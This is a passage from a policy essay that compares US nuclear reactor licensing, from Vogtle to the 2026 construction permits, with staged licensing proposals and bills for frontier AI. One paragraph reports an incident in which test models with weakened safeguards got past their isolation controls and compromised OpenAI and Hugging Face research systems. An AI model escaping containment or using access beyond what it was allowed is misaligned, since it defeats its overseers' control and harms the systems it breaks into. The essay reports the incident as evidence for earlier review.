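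Precise criteria gave the company some protection from the open-ended demands that utilities had faced in the 1970s, because the staff at Vogtle had to base their demands on the wording of the license. Nist and Lopez-Santiago want future criteria to specify only what matters and to allow reasonable margins, which seems sensible but leaves more room for dispute later.

### Approving a process instead of a design

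Some parts of a reactor are hard to specify years in advance. A vendor that sought certification in the early 1990s might not see its design built for 15 years or more, by which time the computers it had chosen for the control room would be obsolete. The NRC dealt with this through design acceptance criteria, a special kind of ITAAC. The vendor describes how it will complete part of the design and what limits the result must satisfy, and the NRC certifies the design on that basis. The company that builds the plant must later show that the finished design followed the process and stays within the limits.

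The NRC accepted this approach in a few areas, mainly digital instruments and controls, the layout and operation of the control room, piping, and radiation shielding. It did so for digital systems because the technology was changing quickly, and for piping because the final calculations depended on equipment that nobody had yet bought.

The AP1000, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle, has a digital protection system that shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. The criteria for this system divided its remaining development into phases, which included defining the system, designing the hardware and software, testing them together and installing them. The company needed reports showing that the development process assigned responsibility for the work, specified what people had to do and controlled changes to the design.

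Approving a reactor before its design is complete brings back some of the uncertainty of a construction permit. The NRC expects a sound process to produce a safe design, much as the AEC relied on future research at Fermi 1. But opponents are in a worse position than they were in 1956, because they can no longer challenge the completed design at a later hearing. If the NRC approves a weak process and the company follows it, opponents have little basis for an objection.

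Yet the alternative was to certify a detailed design that companies would no longer want to build by the time they got a license. Anyone who sets tests for AI models in advance would face the same problem. Approving a process is reasonable if it reliably reveals bad results and the limits on the final product are strict. It is much harder to defend if the evidence is mostly paperwork showing that engineers followed the steps.

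### Vogtle 3 and 4

For more than twenty years nobody held a combined license. The NRC certified four designs between 1997 and 2006 (NRC, *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, 2007), but US utilities never built the first three. In the 2000s the industry announced plans for 22 new reactors. The NRC issued combined licenses for 14, and by 2024 utilities had finished only the two at Vogtle.

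The design for the Vogtle reactors, the AP1000, was still changing shortly before the NRC licensed them. The NRC certified the design in January 2006 and approved extensive amendments in December 2011, including a stronger outer building to withstand the crash of a large aircraft. Vogtle's operator, Southern Nuclear, already had an early site permit and permission to do limited construction.

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
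|---|---|---|
| Combined license issued | February 10, 2012 | February 10, 2012 |
| Planned start of commercial operation | 2016 | 2017 |
| ITAAC when construction ended | 398, down from 875 | 364 |
| Company reported all ITAAC complete | July 29, 2022 | July 20, 2023 |
| NRC finding that allowed fuel loading | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |
| Actual start of commercial operation | July 31, 2023 | April 29, 2024 |

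The owners originally expected the pair to cost about $14 billion. By January 2022 the estimate had risen to $32–34 billion, according to the trade publication Industrial Info Resources. The final total was roughly $35 billion. That includes about $3.7 billion that the owners recovered from Toshiba, the parent company of Westinghouse, after Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 and gave up its role as the main contractor.

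The number of ITAAC fell because Southern Nuclear found the paperwork excessive and asked the NRC to merge related items and delete duplicates, not because the company skipped half the tests. The change reduced the number of notices but created some very large items that the company could not close until near the end of construction.

Under Part 52 the NRC has to approve many changes before the company can make them, and by August 2023 it had reviewed 195 requests to amend the two licenses. The most important parts of a certified design are part of the regulations, so a company that wants to depart from them needs an exemption as well as an amendment. Of the 195 requests, 104 needed both. The NRC also required prior approval for changes to a great deal of less important material. Nist and Lopez-Santiago mention amendments that only edited a bibliography.

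The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 days in 2016. Managers then set a target of 180 days, and reviews became faster. A company that didn't want to wait could ask the NRC whether it objected to the change being made before the review was finished. If the NRC didn't object, the company could go ahead at its own risk, but had to undo the work if the NRC later rejected the amendment. The AEC had made a similar bargain, on a larger scale, with the builders of Fermi 1.

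Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not unnecessarily delay construction, since it nearly always approved amendments by the date the company requested. But they were NRC managers judging their own agency's work, and meeting those dates does not prove that the company needed to ask for so many amendments. The process also required a lot of inspection. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Vogtle's ITAAC manager, Roberts, counted 143,000 hours for both units by mid-2022, including indirect work such as travel and writing reports.

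Still, licensing changes cannot plausibly explain most of the extra $21 billion. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects, and the project lost its main contractor partway through. The builders also started before finishing the detailed engineering. In Reuters' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* (2023), Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan program, lists completing the design before construction among the project's main lessons.

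Part 52 required an essentially complete design for a license, but that design still fell well short of what the builders needed. A regulator can judge whether a cooling system is safe without seeing the drawings that tell a crew where to put every pipe and bracket.

Vogtle 4, the second unit, went more smoothly in some respects. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), a slide presentation, reports about 34,400 hours of direct inspection for Vogtle 3 and 19,100 for Vogtle 4. After loading fuel at Vogtle 3, Southern Nuclear needed urgent license amendments to repair leaks and vibrating pipes, because its operating limits were written for a reactor that had already run at full power. For Vogtle 4, it obtained less restrictive limits in advance for the period before the first chain reaction, when the fuel was much less hazardous.

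### V.C. Summer and NuScale

South Carolina Electric & Gas received combined licenses for two AP1000s at its V.C. Summer plant in March 2012, seven weeks after Vogtle. It stopped work on July 31, 2017, four months after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. The company and its partner, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, had spent about $9 billion. The NRC terminated the licenses in 2019 at the company's request.

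Like Midland's owner in 1984, the companies gave up because they could no longer justify the cost of finishing. The engineering firm Bechtel, which the owners had hired to examine the project in 2015, reported that crews often could not build the design as Westinghouse had issued it, which led to many changes and delays. No regulator had refused permission, and no opponents were holding up an operating license. The combined license had reduced those licensing risks, but it did not protect the owners from construction problems and their cost.

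Early certification can go wrong for a vendor, as it did for NuScale, an Oregon company. At the end of 2016, NuScale applied to certify a small 50-megawatt reactor, with up to 12 reactors in a plant. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020. That November, NuScale announced it would raise each reactor's output to 77 megawatts, mainly to make the plant more economical.

The NRC certified the 50-megawatt version in January 2023 but left three technical questions for whoever applied to build a plant, including whether the steam generator tubes would withstand one kind of unstable flow. Around the same time, NuScale applied for approval of the larger, 77-megawatt version. The group of Utah utilities that had planned to be NuScale's first US customer canceled its project in November 2023 as costs rose. The NRC approved the larger design in May 2025.

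The two designs have much in common, so the NRC could reuse some of its analysis of the first version. But the company had spent years certifying a design that it no longer wanted to sell. Certification helps vendors that can settle on a design and build it repeatedly much more than it helps vendors that are still learning what customers will pay for.

### What the single license changed

The long wait at the end of construction disappeared under Part 52. The NRC allowed Vogtle 3 to load fuel five days after the company reported that it had finished the tests, and Vogtle 4 after eight days. Seabrook had waited more than three years in the 1980s. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of Part 52, because Georgia's government supported Vogtle, while the governor of Massachusetts was trying to stop Seabrook. Nobody knows how well the new system would work if a state opposed a finished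 plant and the plant faced a well-funded legal challenge.

Under Part 52, a refusal also wasted far less money, because it came before construction. The NRC turned down Calvert Cliffs 3 because of its foreign ownership, and in 2022 it rejected an application from the reactor developer Oklo for lack of information. Neither company had begun building its reactor. Two refusals are a small sample, and neither rested on a finding that the reactor was dangerous. But together with the lack of final refusals in the 1980s, they fit the idea that a regulator finds it easier to refuse a license before construction than after.

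The single license required more work at the start and a formal process for changing plans that turned out to be wrong. The amendments at Vogtle show how many details still had to change after the NRC had made its main decision. The license also could not guarantee a competent contractor or a realistic budget. The NRC had expected the greatest benefits to come from building the same design many times, but the United States has so far completed only one pair of AP1000s. The savings in inspection on the second unit are about the only evidence of what a longer series might achieve.

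## 2023–2026: Why new reactor designs went back to two steps

The combined license suits a company that already knows exactly what it wants to build. Developers of several new reactor designs didn't know that yet, so in the 2020s they went back to the two-step process under Part 50. Between December 2023 and November 2026, the NRC issued construction permits for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee, and for three commercial plants: Kemmerer 1 in Wyoming, Clinch River in Tennessee and Long Mott in Texas. None of the four has an operating license yet.

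### Building while the design is still changing

In 2021, TerraPower sent the NRC a plan for licensing the Natrium reactor at Kemmerer 1, the plant it is building. According to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower circles 2023 for Natrium construction permit*, the company preferred separate applications to a combined license because of "the ability to start construction earlier".

Natrium is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, as Fermi 1 was. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026), the NRC had not approved a commercial reactor cooled by anything other than ordinary water in more than 40 years. Under Part 52, TerraPower would have needed an essentially complete safety case for this unfamiliar design before starting nuclear construction, while Part 50 let it start with a preliminary one. But the company accepted the risk, which the National Academies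 warn about, that the second decision will force changes to a nearly complete plant.

Suppose finishing the design before starting construction would delay a plant by two years, at a cost of $200 million a year. Starting early would then save $400 million. If the second review has a one-in-five chance of forcing $1 billion of rebuilding, the company should start early because the expected rebuilding cost is only $200 million, but if the chance is one in two, it should wait because the expected cost rises to $500 million.

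In the Fermi case, Justice Brennan defended the two steps partly by arguing that the company was building at its own risk. At Kemmerer, taxpayers carry some of the risk of having to rebuild, because the project has up to $2 billion in authorized funding from the Department of Energy, according to Power Magazine. That makes an early start more attractive to TerraPower. It also gives the federal government a financial interest in finishing the plant, although a different agency will decide on the license.

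TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024, before it had a permit and a month after the NRC began its formal review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The plant's layout makes an early start easier because much of the equipment stands outside the nuclear part of the site. Molten salt carries heat from the reactor to this separate area, where the plant can store it or use it to generate electricity.

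Kairos Power, the developer of Hermes, uses the two steps differently. It plans to build several small reactors cooled by molten fluoride salt before it sells a commercial model. Kairos Power's *Iterative development* describes a sequence from Hermes to a 50-megawatt plant called Hermes 2 and then to a commercial fleet, which is to supply up to 500 megawatts to Google. These early reactors would give Kairos the kind of prototype that Harvey Brooks found missing at Fermi 1.

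A company that expects to revise its design after each reactor gains little from a license that fixes the design in advance. Even the plans for the first reactor have changed. In the spring of 2026, more than two years after getting its construction permit, Kairos asked the NRC to amend that permit, as the title of the NRC's *Hermes Test Reactor Construction Permit CPTR-6 Amendment Request* (2026) indicates.

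### How long the reviews took

| Plant and applicant | Reactor | Review began | Permit issued | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes (Kairos Power) | Test reactor cooled by molten salt | November 2021 | December 14, 2023 | 24 months |
| Kemmerer 1 (TerraPower) | 345 megawatts, cooled by sodium | May 2024 | March 9, 2026 | 22 months |
| Clinch River (Tennessee Valley Authority) | 300 megawatts, cooled by water | July 2025 | September 29, 2026 | 14 months |
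| Long Mott (a subsidiary of Dow) | Four units of 80 megawatts, cooled by gas | May 2025 | November 9, 2026 | 18 months |

The Hermes dates come from the NRC's *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes*. Kairos applied to build Hermes 2 in July 2023 and received its permits 16 months later, according to the NRC's *Hermes 2*.

Sources differ on the date of the Kemmerer permit. The NRC (2026) announced in a March 4 press release that the commissioners had authorized the permit, but staff issued it on March 9, according to a later NRC notice. World Nuclear News reports that the review took 18 months instead of the planned 27. That figure roughly fits the technical work, which ended in December 2025, but TerraPower did not receive its permit until 22 months after the review began.

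All four reviews were quick by historical standards. In Ehrlich's sample from the mid-1970s, utilities waited an average of about 31 months for the same decision. The comparison is a little unfair to the older NRC, though, because recent applicants did much of the work before the official review began. *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update* (Wilson, 2026) lists more than 60 meetings between TerraPower and the NRC before the application, as well as 15 approved topical reports. Each report covers one technical subject so that the NRC need not review it again in the main application. Wilson, who runs regulatory affairs at TerraPower, credits this early work for the speed of the review.

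Clinch River had other advantages. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had held an early site permit there since 2019. Its reactor, the BWRX-300, is related to a larger design that the NRC had already certified, and a Canadian utility is building the first BWRX-300, as World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) explains. These advantages probably help explain why this was the fastest of the four reviews.

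Kemmerer fell behind schedule despite a quick review. In 2021 TerraPower hoped to apply for the construction permit in August 2023 and the operating license in March 2026. It filed the first application in March 2024, and as of July 2026 it aimed to file the second by March 2028. The NRC's formal review accounts for little of that two-year delay.

### A permit that nobody has to use

Dow, the chemical company, now has permission to build four reactors beside its Seadrift plant in Texas, but it has not decided to build them. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow still has to finish the engineering and get its board's approval. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and construction could begin later in the decade. TVA has not announced a construction date for Clinch River. It is still negotiating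 costs with its partners, and its chief executive does not want local customers to pay for a first-of-a-kind plant that benefits everyone else.

In financial terms, a construction permit is an option, because the holder may build but does not have to. Suppose Dow's project is equally likely to gain $1 billion or lose $1 billion, depending on construction costs that will become clearer once other companies have built similar plants. Committing today would be worth nothing on average, while waiting and building only if costs turn out low enough would be worth $500 million, before subtracting the cost of delay. Dow could also wait without a permit, so the permit does not create all of that value, but it lets the company move quickly once it decides to build.

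Dow's caution also weakens Justice Douglas's objection about the momentum of money already spent. If Dow finishes the engineering before it commits major capital, it will have less money at stake while the design is uncertain, but it will also give up the early start that attracted TerraPower to Part 50. The permit mostly gives Dow a favorable judgment on the site and the basic design, which should help it talk to suppliers and investors and prepare the next application.

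The option eventually expires because the permit has a latest completion date. The evidence also ages. NRC staff based their judgment of Long Mott on information that Dow's subsidiary submitted through September 2026, some of which could be several years old when construction starts.

The number of permits is therefore a poor predictor of how many reactors will run, as the cancellations of the 1980s showed. TerraPower, at least, has used its permit and had officially begun building the power plant by late April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

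### Executive Order 14300 and the new rules

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directs the NRC to replace its flexible schedules with fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a final decision on an application to construct and operate a new reactor and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. To enforce these deadlines, the order calls for caps on the hourly fees that the NRC can charge applicants. The order refers to a single application to construct and operate, but a developer using Part 50 files separate applications for construction and operation. At Long Mott, the NRC scheduled 18 months for the construction application alone.

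The order also called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, in November 2026. The main changes of that year had reached different stages:

| Change | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final, March 2026 | Gives developers of any type of reactor a third licensing route |
| Use of government reactor authorizations | Final, October 2026 | Lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors |
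| Part 57 | Proposed, May 2026 | Would create a route for microreactors and others with similar risks |
| General licensing overhaul | Proposed, July 2026 | Would rewrite much of the existing licensing system |

The NRC finished Part 53 too late for the four plants, whose developers had already applied. The rule sets performance criteria that do not depend on a reactor's type of coolant. Developers can use some combination of analysis, test programs, prototypes and operating experience to show that a reactor's safety features work. But they still have to choose between two licenses and one, so the rule does not remove the tradeoff that TerraPower faced.

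The July proposal is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). It would allow more work before a permit and make it harder for the NRC to require design changes during construction under Parts 52 and 53. A developer using two steps under Part 53 might get a fast first review of a preliminary design and then more protection against later demands for design changes. A regulator uses those demands to correct anything the first review missed.

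The Departments of Energy and War can authorize demonstration reactors without an NRC license. Under the October rule, an applicant can use such an authorization to show that a design's safety features work, if the government has tested the design and it has proved able to function safely. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) dates the final rule to October 22. The rule's text, published by the NRC, amends Parts 50 and 53 and also covers applications under Part 52.

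The applicant must explain how the authorization meets each NRC requirement it is meant to satisfy. The applicant must also address any changes, such as those to the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the safety case. A demonstration reactor may be safe on a remote government site for reasons that do not apply next to a chemical plant.

Testing a reactor at a government site is in principle a good way to improve a first review, because it provides roughly the remote prototype that the most cautious advisers on Fermi 1 wanted. But the executive order goes further than the evidence justifies. Under the order, the NRC should consider only risks from the new commercial use and not revisit those already addressed by the department that tested the reactor. The Department of Energy promotes and pays for new reactors, so the order partly revives the conflict of interest that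 Congress removed when it split up the AEC in 1975.

The order also narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had doubts about Fermi 1. The NRC must reduce the committee's role to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The effect was visible at Long Mott, where the committee examined "the unique, novel, and noteworthy topics affecting the safety case" and reported on October 16, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026).

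Limiting the committee's review to noteworthy topics spares experts from rereading familiar material, which is sensible for a water-cooled reactor that resembles many others. It's riskier for a new type of reactor, because someone has to decide in advance which topics are noteworthy. Few people would have listed the liner that caused Fermi 1's fuel melt. But the committee had much more freedom in the 1960s and did not prevent that accident.

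### Does a faster first review leave more for the second?

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that with Long Mott the agency had proved it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines". The record partly supports him. Much of the time saved at Kemmerer and Clinch River came from work the NRC and the applicants had already done, which is a better way to save time than skipping questions. The first review is also supposed to be limited. At Long Mott, staff found reasonable assurance, based on the preliminary design, that the final design would conform to its safety basis with adequate margin. That finding is a forecast, and another year studying the same preliminary documents might not have improved it much.

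Supporters also argue that a mistake at the construction permit stage cannot yet hurt anyone. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) welcomed the Kemmerer decision as a major milestone but noted that the permit does not authorize operation. But similar reasoning helped make the NRC slow to act at Zimmer and Midland.

Critics worry about the questions that the NRC leaves open. When staff finished their safety evaluation of Kemmerer in December 2025, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to the plant's lack of a conventional containment building, the thick structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. TerraPower relies instead on "functional containment", a set of barriers that together are supposed to do the same job. Staff did not reach a final conclusion on whether these barriers would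 perform well enough, because the design and analysis were still preliminary. Lyman argued that adding a containment building once construction had begun would be utterly impractical.

TerraPower reasonably answers that conventional containment has to withstand a burst of steam from high-pressure water, while Natrium's sodium stays at low pressure. Even so, Lyman's point about timing holds. If the barriers turn out to be inadequate, the NRC will have to require an extremely expensive change, refuse the license or read the evidence more generously.

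Most of the other work left for Kemmerer's second review is less troubling. TerraPower's *Regulatory Engagement Plan for the Kemmerer Unit 1 Operating License Application* (2025) sorts it into new topical reports, exemptions from NRC rules, and topical reports that the NRC reviewed for the permit but must review again because TerraPower has revised them. Wilson's list of planned submissions includes a vibration assessment program, more work on qualifying the fuel, the plant's operating limits and the thresholds for declaring an emergency. Postponing the final operating limits is a normal part of two-step licensing, because nobody can write them for an unfinished plant.

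An open question matters more when the answer would be harder to change later. Changing an operating limit takes paperwork and perhaps reduces output. A failed fuel test could delay the start by years, but the company can replace the fuel and keep the building. The containment question is the worst kind to leave open, because changing the answer could mean demolishing the building.

Long Mott may have a similar problem with its surroundings. According to World Nuclear News, the designers expect the fuel's protective coating to justify an emergency planning zone of about 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional plant. A zone that small would avoid most of the evacuation problems that Shoreham and Seabrook had, and it is part of the case for putting reactors next to a factory. If the NRC insisted on a much larger zone at the second review, Dow could not move the plant.

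None of this shows that the deadlines caused the NRC to postpone anything. The Kemmerer review began a year before the executive order, and under Part 50 regulators have always left questions for later. ANS's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* reports that the NRC and TerraPower were still working through several technical topics in mid-2025, including the documents supporting the plant's estimates of accident risk and how engineers had classified some of its equipment. A fairer test would compare the permit's open questions with those from a slower review, but the plants are so different that this would be hard.

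The second reviews will provide better evidence, and Kemmerer's is likely to be the first for a commercial plant. The NRC has little recent practice at them, having last granted a power reactor an operating license under Part 50 in 2015, to Watts Bar 2. TerraPower told Power Magazine that it wants to load fuel in 2030. If it applies in March 2028 and the NRC takes 18 months, the agency will have to settle the containment question around the end of 2029, when the plant should be nearly finished.

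## 2023–2026: Proposals to approve frontier AI in stages

People proposed licenses for frontier AI before the NRC issued its first construction permit for Hermes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licensing the deployment of the most capable models "and potentially the development" too. Some contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though those listed did not necessarily endorse every claim.

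Anderljung and colleagues described something close to the Collingridge dilemma. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, so a review before training may miss them. But once a developer has deployed a model, it is hard to prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly. They emphasized review before deployment more than review before training. Their minimum standards called for a thorough risk assessment before deployment and for outside experts to examine the model. They thought frontier models would probably need risk assessments before training as well, but described that practice as nascent.

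### Two early schemes for authorizing training

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a full procedure. A developer would need a Training Authorization before training a model above some large computation threshold. The authorization would cover the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its abilities would progress, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

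The regulator would monitor training, during which it and the developer would list the requirements for deployment and plan experiments to test each one. Once training ended, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would get a document stating how it could legally deploy the model and which precautions it had to keep up.

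The Training Authorization is much like a construction permit, since both rest on a forecast. Its tests would be written during training, whereas the NRC fixes a list of tests before construction under Part 52, which caused trouble at Vogtle, and writes no such list under Part 50. Writing the tests during training would let a regulator learn something about the model before deciding what to test, but the developer would already have spent a lot of money by the time it found out what its model had to pass.

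The scheme takes most of its features from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies types of aircraft, rather than from the NRC. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. It also acknowledges several obstacles for AI. A developer might use a model internally without permission. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to deploy, or reliable experiments for each one. The amount of computation is also a crude way to identify dangerous models.

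Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, drew directly on nuclear regulation and proposed introducing similar rules for frontier AI gradually. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Belfield noted that companies submit similar cases when they build and operate nuclear plants. Eventually, companies might need a regulator's approval before each run. The regulator might also use independent tests of the finished model to decide whether to authorize deployment.

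Belfield also suggested how a government could enforce this. Training a frontier model takes a huge concentration of advanced chips, and the government could refuse to let a company accumulate them unless the company accepted oversight.

He expected the extra burden to be small because companies already assess risks when they plan an expensive training run. That seems optimistic given the history of reactor licensing. TerraPower presumably planned its reactor carefully too, but still met the NRC dozens of times before applying.

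### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June 2026

Two leading developers published detailed proposals within eight days of each other in June 2026. Both proposals focused on the second review and left out approval before training.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, refers to Collingridge by name to explain why the company did not support binding rules earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that serious risks might come but not what form they would take. Detailed rules might have demanded useless work and missed the real dangers, so the company supported laws that only required disclosure. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, but he still worried about rigid lists of requirements. From experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, he thought it very likely that requirements of little importance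 would take up 95 percent of the effort, a problem similar to the one with the paint at Vogtle.

The framework from Anthropic (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results when they released a substantially more capable model, issue a broader risk report every six months, and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. The risk reports would also cover models that companies used only internally, if these were substantially riskier than the ones they sold.

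Under the framework, an agency trying to stop a dangerous model could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. But Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any of these remedies. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk and be able to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

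Under Anthropic's framework, a model goes into use unless somebody stops it, whereas a reactor cannot operate until the NRC makes the positive finding required for an operating license.

OpenAI's blueprint (reproduced with a commentary on each provision in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) goes less far. Once the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had enough expertise and staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

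Khan accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and the public. But she objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluator was busiest, and that publishing a warning does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. She suggests a time-limited extension when the evaluator is late. By contrast, if the NRC misses a deadline, the applicant still has no license.

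### Amodei's November essay adds training

Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would apply before a model's release. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test the models, and evaluators embedded in the company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presented an unacceptable risk.

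One reason to review a model well before release is that it can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. A review just before public release would have come too late. Reviewers could at least have asked before training how OpenAI planned to contain the models during tests, although the company had controls in place and presumably thought they would work.

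In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations cited recent incidents of this kind. They asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally".

Amodei's outline has the company carry out a risk assessment and gives the government the power to block training. A utility, by contrast, may not build a reactor until the NRC grants a construction permit. In practice, the difference might be small if the government read every assessment before training began, and large if it lacked the staff to do so.

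He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The closest equivalent in reactor licensing is a low-power license, which lets the operator start running a plant but not yet at full power, where the risk is greatest. The waiting period would be most useful if people spent it studying the model.

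Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used his group's model to estimate that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, and he stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. He supports the wait but thinks it should be longer.

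Lifland also supports the power to block models. Amodei wanted "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary decisions, but Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. This difficulty applies to any first review, and the AEC's advisers faced it with Fermi 1.

### The bills in Congress

The best-developed early bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. As introduced, it covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, and the very largest would also hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department to check their practices continuously. Because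 the bill regulated the company more than the individual model, it had no obvious equivalent of either reactor license.

In September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that went further. The proposals under discussion would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a decision in federal court. Sources in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) say the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Another Senate bill would instead give evaluators 45 days' access to a model before release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the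 senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October. The title of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) indicates that they also include a federal role in testing.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Amodei's essay, which proposed a power to block training as well as release, appeared about six weeks later.

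*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals under consideration by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act comes closest to an operating license, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model.

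| Proposal | Stage reviewed | What the developer must show | Who can refuse | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step reactor licensing | Before construction and before fuel loading | Reasonable assurance of safety, on a preliminary and then a final design | The NRC | The company waits |
| *Certified Safe* | Before training and before deployment | Expected abilities and security, then passing results on agreed tests | The regulator, at both stages | The developer waits |
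| Belfield, final form | Before training and before release | A safety case, then independent test results | The regulator, at both stages | The developer waits |
| Anthropic's June framework | Mainly deployed models | Published risk reports and an independent evaluation | An agency, possibly only through a court | There is no approval to wait for, but a missing evaluation can be a violation |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Before public release | The evaluator's findings and the company's response | Nobody | The developer may release the model |
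| Senate negotiators' draft | Before release | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | The government, subject to the courts | Undecided in September |
| Amodei's November essay | Training, internal deployment and release | A risk assessment and outside test results | The government | Left for legislation to settle |
| FRONTIER Act | Ongoing audits of the company | A published safety framework that it follows | The government, in the revised version | No prior approval required |
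| MONITOR Act | Before release | Results good enough for approval | The regulator | The developer waits |

The proposals that require approval at both stages come from researchers. Most of those from companies and Congress call for reviewing the model once it exists, so that evaluators can test it instead of arguing about forecasts. But by the time the regulator can first refuse approval, the developer has already paid for the training. Amodei's essay is the exception, but it does not require approval before training starts.

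The proposals also differ on the role of the states. OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate draft would override state laws on the same risks, while none of the three December proposals would override stricter state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. In reactor regulation, by contrast, the federal government controls nuclear safety, and the Price-Anderson Act provides indemnity for reactor operators.

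### What is law and what is voluntary

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation, require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but none sets up a license.

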